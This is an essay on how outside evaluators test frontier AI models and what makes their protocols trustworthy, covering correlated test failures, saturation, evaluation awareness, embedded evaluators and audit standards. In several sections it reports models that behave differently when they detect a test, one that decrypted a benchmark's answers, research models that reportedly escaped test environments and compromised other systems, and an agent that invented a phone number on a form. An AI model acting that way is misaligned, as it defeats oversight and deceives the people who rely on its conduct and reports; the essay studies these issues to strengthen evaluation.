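3 in 10,000 is probably far too optimistic, because people who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one anti-missile program without discussing it. In 1984 they ran every version on a million test cases. Each version was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on some cases. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

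AI graders have the same weakness. If n graders have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten graders built on small open models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Three stronger graders from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

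Such estimates depend on how much agreement the analyst expects. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that evidence of models agreeing too much can almost disappear when the analyst makes different choices. One such choice is to allow for some questions being harder than others. When Hossain and colleagues did this, the correlation among leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. For an evaluator, the reason for the agreement matters less than the result, because a danger that everyone overlooks goes undetected even if it was hard to spot.

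Now suppose that all five tests miss the same 10% of dangers, perhaps because these dangers appear only when the model has a tool that no evaluator gives it. Each test also misses one in nine of the remaining dangers, independently of the others. Each test still misses 20% of dangers overall, but the chance that all five miss a given danger is now about 10%, roughly 300 times as high as before. Adding more tests of the same kind would not bring that chance below 10%.

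### What evaluators gain by sharing

A shared test makes results comparable and spreads the cost of building it. It also lets evaluators find each other's bugs, as the government institutes did with their maths test. These benefits can outweigh the loss of variety. If the five evaluators pooled their budgets and built one test that missed only 5% of dangers, it would miss fewer than five separate tests that share a 10% blind spot, though far more than five independent tests.

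Separate tests also raise more false alarms. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and any flag delays a release. One shared test would delay 10% of safe models, while five independent tests would delay 41%.

Researchers who study automated decisions have a similar argument about algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations rely on one algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off, because the organisations all make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, and finds that considerations of agency count both for and against it. The argument is mainly about hiring, where a job that one applicant loses usually goes to another,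 whereas nobody gains to offset the harm when every safety test misses the same danger.

### How a common test goes wrong

A shared test can be harmful if it checks something easier to measure than the risk itself. Many safety tests show a model a warning sign and check whether it stops. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested whether four leading models look for warning signs in the first place. The models that looked most often weren't necessarily the ones that stopped most often after finding one. If everyone used the usual kind of test, a model that stops when it sees a problem but rarely checks for one would pass everywhere.

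Models can also outgrow a test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, did the analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

Suppose the two models score 92% and 90% on a benchmark with 400 questions. To stop large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so they calculate the error as if there were only 20. The index is then 0.95, which counts as very high. With all 400 questions, it would be 0.38, which is only moderate. When they tried the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much better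 supported than their count of 29.

Bigger benchmarks were less prone to saturation. Hiding the questions didn't seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Safety tests are saturating too. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which says the model saturates many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. A saturated test of a dangerous capability can still give a warning, but it can't show how much more dangerous the next model is, and lock-in may keep it in use anyway.

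Developers may also train towards a common test, sometimes without meaning to, and they gain more by doing so when more evaluators rely on it. A task precise enough for software to grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that the testing platform Harbor also serves as a training platform. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI reported that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected whether models had seen the relevant code in training, rather than their general coding ability.

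### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute encountered it when testing whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports no sabotage. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, it mentioned in more than a third of cases that it might be in a test. A model might behave well in a test and sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught.

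The institute made its simulation realistic enough that the models could barely distinguish routine coding tasks in it from real ones. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the work in them was unusually sensitive. A more realistic simulation may not solve this, since the sensitivity comes from the task itself.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than each company's older ones. Models may notice less when nobody asks them to look.

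Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does, and the change can go in either direction:

- In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment in one environment.
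- In *SayDo* (2026), which includes tests of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs when it seemed to suspect a test and 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the model may have been more suspicious of tasks with obvious dangers.
- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured had a large effect, and a correct description moved results in the opposite direction from a wrong one.

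An evaluator therefore can't simply adjust every safety score downwards. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. If every evaluator used the same recognisable test, all their scores would contain the same unknown error.

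Popular tests are also easier for models to identify. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the public benchmark BrowseComp and decrypted its answers. A model might still recognise that a new private test is a test, but it couldn't look up the answers.

### Who looks after a safety benchmark?

Someone has to notice these problems and fix or retire the test. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for about an hour each in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Only one updated a benchmark regularly, and that developer also estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

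They had little reason to. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never really learned whether anyone used it. The developers in industry said their companies relied on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of real use and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. They said these internal tests changed constantly.

The researchers interviewed only five people, whom they found mainly through their own contacts and social media. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so the findings may not apply to tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But they offer a plausible reason why public safety tests go out of date, which is that people don't maintain tests they don't use.

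The field also has no norms for retiring a benchmark. Software developers publish version numbers and warn users when they stop supporting a program, but a benchmark can stay in use for years without any such notice. Li, Tang and colleagues want academics and companies to agree on what should trigger a revision, such as saturation or a change in what people consider harmful. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that designers set the retirement rules when they create a benchmark.

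Companies rarely share their internal tests or let outsiders examine them. These tests may already differ in ways that could protect against shared errors, but outsiders cannot check. Five companies with five secret tests could all have overlooked the same danger.

The right answers to a test can be uncertain. One interviewee said that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful in conversations about mental health, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Some interviewees saw such disagreement as an obstacle to overcome, while others thought a benchmark should represent it. A single answer key makes scores easy to compare but hides the disagreement.

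### Testing without a standard procedure

Some researchers have deliberately given up standardisation. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, often involving real websites and services. People can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they judge the result largely by reading a record of what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues propose these evaluations to complement benchmarks.

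In their first one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent created a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details.

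A pass mark would have hidden much of what the researchers learned. When Apple asked for a phone number, the agent invented one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing. The project cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had replied. The agent eventually found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

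The researchers told the agent that it was in an evaluation. This matters less for a capability test, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can, whether or not it knew people were watching. The same reasoning doesn't apply to tests of honesty or sabotage.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a later project in which agents tackled the same research as an existing study. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, never fundamentally changed their approach, and ignored strict length limits for their papers. These details help explain where they went wrong, which a low score alone would not.

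Replacing a shared test with individual projects makes results harder to compare. Results can differ more between two runs of one agent than between two agents, so a few runs aren't enough to rank models. The internet also changes, and an agent that repeats a task a year later may find a description of the first attempt. Experts must spend time judging the work, and some projects are expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer.

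One failure in an open-world evaluation is also weak evidence that an agent can't do a task, though a success is strong evidence that it can. If an agent can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of five, a single run will miss that ability 80% of the time, and three runs will miss it about half the time.

### A small common core with different tests around it

The best argument for one fixed protocol is that a developer that must report a specific test can't search for a more flattering one. Evaluators who mainly want to measure progress over time also need a fixed procedure, because otherwise they can't tell whether scores changed because of the models or the tests.

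Evaluators could keep many of these benefits by all running the same small core of automatically graded tests and reporting the results in the same way. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend version-locked evaluation, which would let evaluators keep the core fixed for a stated period and then replace it openly. Outside the core, evaluators would use different tasks, scaffolds and graders to look for dangers that the core misses.

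The value of those extra tests depends more on how much they differ from the core than on how good each one is individually. Suppose the core misses 5% of dangers. A second test that also misses 5%, but shares four fifths of its misses with the core, would leave 4% undetected. A much worse test that misses 40%, independently of the core, would leave only 2% undetected.

Hossain and colleagues found something similar with AI graders. Six leading models together were worth only about 1.9 independent graders, and adding five weaker open models raised that to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six leading models. But three of the leading models did better on their own, at 93.3%, so a simple vote can waste the extra information. An evaluator with several different safety tests shouldn't average the results or let the majority decide. If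 one test finds a danger and four don't, someone should investigate that finding. Investigating before delaying a release would also reduce needless delays from false alarms.

There is a stronger case for using a common core with varied tests than for using one fixed protocol to decide whether a model is safe to release. A fixed protocol gives developers and models a single target, and if everyone uses it, no other test can reveal what it misses. The evidence is indirect, because the measurements of shared errors come from students' programs and AI graders, not from safety tests. The advantage also depends on evaluators choosing tests that really differ, and on the developer not controlling which results they publish. Five similar sets of questions would cost more than one shared test and might catch hardly any more dangers.

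## What makes a voluntary protocol trustworthy?

Even if the tests are sound, a developer can make an outside evaluation misleading without changing the scores. It can give the evaluator an old model, allow three days for work that needs three weeks, or delete the most worrying paragraph from the report. It can also choose an evaluator who wants to be invited back.

Evaluators have therefore started to agree on the conditions they need for their work, as well as on how to run tests. These agreements are voluntary too, and some prevent much less than they seem to.

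### Minimum conditions for an outside evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's eight founding members include METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

AEF-1 doesn't tell evaluators which tests to run. It describes what they need in order to reach their own conclusions, and it has a checklist that they can publish with their results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main conditions, each of which guards against a different failure:

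| Condition | What AEF-1 calls for | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | At least open-ended questions to the model, and ideally a view of its internals | The evaluator sees only the conversations the company has picked |
| **Resources** | Enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests | The evaluator tries one prompt, the model fails, and the report calls it harmless |
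| **Analytic autonomy** | Control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | The company chooses questions it knows its model will pass |
| **Disclosure of method** | An account of how the evaluator did the work | Readers can't tell a thorough test from a hurried one |

The evidence for the resources condition is particularly good because a hurried evaluator could easily have missed the setup in which OpenAI's model did much better on ARC-AGI-3.

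Disclosing the method may not be enough if readers don't know what the test was for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and where its results apply.

Two evaluators could meet every condition in AEF-1 and still get scores 20 points apart, because the standard produces agreement on principles but not procedures. It also has a short record, and the early adopters the Forum points to (Transluce, METR and SecureBio) are all founding members. Their adoption is weak evidence that other evaluators will accept the standard, and no evidence that it makes findings more accurate.

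### Why evaluators want to work inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before then, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators can't learn by questioning a model. A model that recognises tests may also behave well in all of them.

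Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that year that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece for the journal Science, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

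One remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access inside an AI company similar to that of an employee. After the heads of several AI companies had backed the idea, the Forum published an open letter on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on all leading developers to accept five conditions:

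- **Independence.** The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and doesn't make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Variety.** Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
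- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report doesn't cost evaluators their funding or bring a lawsuit.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

This goes well beyond what the industry had agreed on before. When the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described its members' practices for third-party assessments, it recommended these assessments "where appropriate", which lets a developer skip any assessment it considers inappropriate.

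### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it would give a team from METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

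OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details.

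| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| **Company's power over the report** | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
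| **What the evaluator can reveal about these limits** | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the conclusions depended on it | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and looks for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

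OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but considers the pledge unmet. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step.

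One of the more important restrictions covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one of them but can't publish anything it finds there. A public report on released models could therefore be entirely accurate and still leave out the most dangerous thing Transluce saw. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over OpenAI would know what was left out.

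Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose Apollo hears ten relevant facts in interviews, seven reassuring and three worrying, and can't confirm any of them independently. If OpenAI attests only to the seven, the report must leave out the three worrying ones. Apollo can state that OpenAI refused three attestations and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is much better than no disclosure, but readers still wouldn't know what was left out.

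### Access that readers can't check

The strongest evidence that access to private material helps is METR's review of a claim Anthropic made about its research speed. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

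Anthropic's public statement was true, and its private report described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3. Testing a finished model would not have corrected that impression, because it was about the company's research.

The same work also shows how little of the evidence may reach the public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers.

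That purpose is reasonable and probably fits the Forum's exceptions for intellectual property and public safety, so the evidence might still have been withheld under the limits in the Forum's letter. Those limits prevent a company from hiding a finding because it is embarrassing, but they still let it withhold secrets that are unsafe to publish. METR did publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which readers can use to judge how much they have to take on trust.

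Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that promises of access lead to useful results. An evaluator could spend months in a company's office and produce only an impression. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

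Embedding evaluators in a company can give them the access they need to produce strong evidence, but it doesn't ensure that others can repeat their work. When Singapore's institute got the wrong score on a maths test, other institutes found the bug by comparing code and logs. Nobody can do this for a team that is alone inside a company. METR and Apollo could check each other's work on OpenAI's models if both examined at least one of the same questions and compared their findings before either published.

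A voluntary protocol is also more trustworthy if the evaluator commits to publishing the results before seeing them. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model at least a week before release. An auditor would run the tests, if necessary with both the company's own set-up and a standard one, and publish all the scores at launch. The company could not withhold a bad result, but it would still tell the auditor which tests to run, so it could avoid the ones it expected to fail.

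### How much assurance does an audit provide?

METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI both count as embedded evaluation, but they differ greatly in depth. A reader who knows only the label could mistake one for the other. A developer in the earlier example of strict and lenient tests had no commercial reason to correct that kind of mistake.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. In an audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They also compare the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards.

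| Level | What the auditors can establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mostly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for leading developers |
| **AAL-2** | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
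| **AAL-3** | More of the same, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

At the level of the scale that Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors still can't rule out that the company is deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and donors to fund research that would make the two highest levels possible.

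They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. Shopping around could be a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of four auditors would miss a certain fault 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would miss it is 59%. A company that could see all four sets of preliminary findings before deciding whom to hire could often get a clean report without pressuring anyone.

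The case for these assurance levels rests largely on experience in other industries, such as financial auditing and product testing. The comparison is sensible because auditors in those fields also examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders use. But accountants have had a long time to agree on what a company's books should look like, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to test for honesty. A high assurance level can show that the auditors saw what they needed, but not that their tests measured what they were meant to measure.

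The proposal's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and would presumably get more of it. (According to the paper, being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.) Their experience makes them worth listening to, but they have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to involve other people in setting the levels.

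### Designing a test without being able to run it

AEF-1 assumes that an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. Adan and colleagues look at an earlier obstacle, that many evaluators don't control what they need to run a test at all.

Authority over an evaluation can be divided into two kinds. Design authority is the power to decide what a test measures, which tasks it uses and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test depends on. Someone with only design authority can write an excellent test but still needs a cloud provider or an AI company to let them run it.

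The researchers studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African teams often contributed data, knowledge of languages and test tasks, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure and the overall framework. Projects with authority over design but not infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

To test whether scarce resources in Africa alone explained this division, Adan and colleagues also classified what each of the international network's ten member institutes had done in the three joint testing exercises. They found a similar division among mostly wealthy countries, with the institutes that led each exercise also running the models. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

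Kenya is the network's only African member. Its role grew from annotating answers to designing tasks. For the exercise on agents, its researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the report lists them as co-authors. But no record was found of Kenya running any of the models. If Kenya's institute had doubted a result, it might have had to ask another country to repeat the test.

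That conclusion is limited because the researchers worked from published documents. A lack of documented model runs doesn't prove that Kenya did none, and Adan and colleagues say that the division of work doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own. The small number of visible projects may also not represent African evaluation as a whole. Some results also depend on how the researchers coded funding. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but free credits from a technology company as only partly so. An institute whose grant is about to run out might not feel much more independent than one that relies on free credits.

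Still, the distinction is useful outside Africa. Transluce, one of the better-known evaluators in the United States, has editorial control of its report on OpenAI, but it will work on OpenAI's devices, with computing power that OpenAI pays for. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce therefore has a lot of design authority but very little infrastructure authority. It can publish what OpenAI refused, which lets readers see this dependence but doesn't remove it.

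### Former colleagues and future employers

An evaluator with excellent access and full editorial control may still have personal reasons to go easy on a company. AEF-1 addresses this with questions about ownership, control and employment. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these questions have large gaps.

The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last week or starts there next week can answer no. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer was still no. METR disclosed this, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but the checklist question didn't require them.

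Scientific journals commonly require authors to disclose competing interests from further back. PNAS, for example, counts any from the 48 months before submission. Under a rule like that, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a report covering OpenAI would have to declare the move. Bak-Coleman found such a case where the report's AEF-1 checklist did not include the move.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Readers of an unfavourable report on OpenAI would want to know about the stake, and they might also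 want to know that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

Other objections concern friendship and outlook more than money. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would usually have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and rejects Anthropic's comparison with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

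METR and its defenders have responded to some of these concerns. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports for Axios that METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to a board member of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, but METR says the board appointment came after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at AI companies are well placed to test AI models.

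The point about expertise is a good argument against banning such people, but not against disclosing their history, which takes almost no effort. An evaluator could also limit their role. Heart specialists who write joint guidelines for two American medical associations can discuss recommendations that affect a company they have ties to, but can't vote on them. Similarly, a former Anthropic employee could explain how Anthropic's systems work and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

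Conflicts of interest from a recent job are easier to manage than those from the hope of future work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors has a section on them. But cooling-off periods would do little about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope can affect a report even if nobody threatens the evaluator, and its influence would be very hard to detect. Having several sources of funding helps a little. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that evaluators draw on companies, governments and donors, so that no evaluator depends on a single funder. But an evaluator that takes no company money still needs access to the company's models, and Bak-Coleman points out that donors can also have stakes in AI companies.

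Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has worked extensively on the dangers of AI. These ties could bias evaluations in opposite directions. Someone who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to be lenient, while someone convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe may be too ready to see danger in an ambiguous result.

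The main danger of a shared outlook is that several evaluators overlook the same thing, as the AI graders did. This isn't a conflict of interest in the usual sense, and disclosure wouldn't fix it. Using several organisations with different viewpoints, as the Forum calls for, is the right kind of remedy, but only if the viewpoints really differ. Curi's article gives no evidence that a shared outlook has changed a result, and the critics haven't shown that a less specialised evaluator would have done the work better.

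### Who can change the protocol?

An evaluator can meet all these conditions and still mislead people by changing the protocol without clearly saying so. Suppose model X scores 40% on version 1 of a test. The evaluator then improves the grader, and model Y scores 48% on version 2. If the evaluator reports both scores under the same test name, Y looks 8 points more capable than X. But X scores 47% when rerun on version 2, so 7 of those 8 points came from the change in the grader.

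To keep readers from mistaking a change in the protocol for a change in the models, its maintainers need to put a version number on every score, publish what changed, and run a few old models on both versions. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions for readers doesn't require a new version number, but any change that could affect a result does, even a fix that everyone agrees on.

Evaluation conditions need versions for the same reason. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 as "Version 1, updated December 4, 2025". This label alone doesn't show whether the update changed any of the conditions. If the Forum closed the gap on recent employment, readers couldn't tell whether a report that claimed only to follow AEF-1 meant the old conditions or the new ones. The evaluator would need to name the exact version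 and keep a copy of the text.

Who decides on a change varies a great deal:

| Protocol | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The AI Evaluator Forum | Members may avoid rules that would be awkward for themselves |
| METR's time horizon | METR | One organisation's mistake affects everyone who cites the chart |
| NIST's guidance | NIST, after public comments | Drafts take months while models change |
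| Terms for embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator, by contract | The company can offer worse terms next time |

The Forum's members are the best qualified to tighten the rules on conflicts of interest, but the new rules would also affect their staff the most. The Forum could reduce this problem by publishing proposed changes for comment, as NIST does, and explaining why it rejected any objections. Companies could likewise publish the full terms for their embedded evaluators at each renewal, so that outsiders could see whether access had shrunk.

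Findings can go out of date even when the protocol stays the same. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion when one of them no longer holds. If an auditor found that a model couldn't carry out a cyberattack without internet access, the finding would lapse on the day the company connected the model to the internet. This only works if someone notices the change, and for a model used only internally, that would have to be the company or an evaluator who still had inside access.

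## What would a standards body or a law add?

A company can end an evaluator's access or stop using a benchmark whenever it likes, because nobody can enforce a voluntary protocol. But authority without a protocol doesn't work well either, as events in the US showed in June 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or agreed test for deciding when to allow it. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

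That summer the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three want outsiders to test these models before release and a body to set standards and certify compliance, but they disagree about who should have final authority.

### Hassabis's plan, step by step

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a US standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street firms and licenses the people who work there. Its members' fees pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. The AI version would work like this:

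1. The US sets up the body, and AI companies provide most of the money. Large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and staff whom the companies would also like to hire. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board.
2. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not people can download it. All other models are exempt.
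3. The body writes the test protocols, at first in consultation with the developers. It works with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that bear on national security.
4. Developers voluntarily submit their frontier-class models up to 30 days before release.
5. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter, and retires those that have become saturated. In time it builds private tests without the developers' help, so that they can't train towards them.
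6. Once the protocol has proved "effective and robust", developers have to pass it before they can deploy a frontier-class model in the US.

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the protocol had proved effective. This matters because developers who helped write the tests would then argue over whether the tests should bind them.

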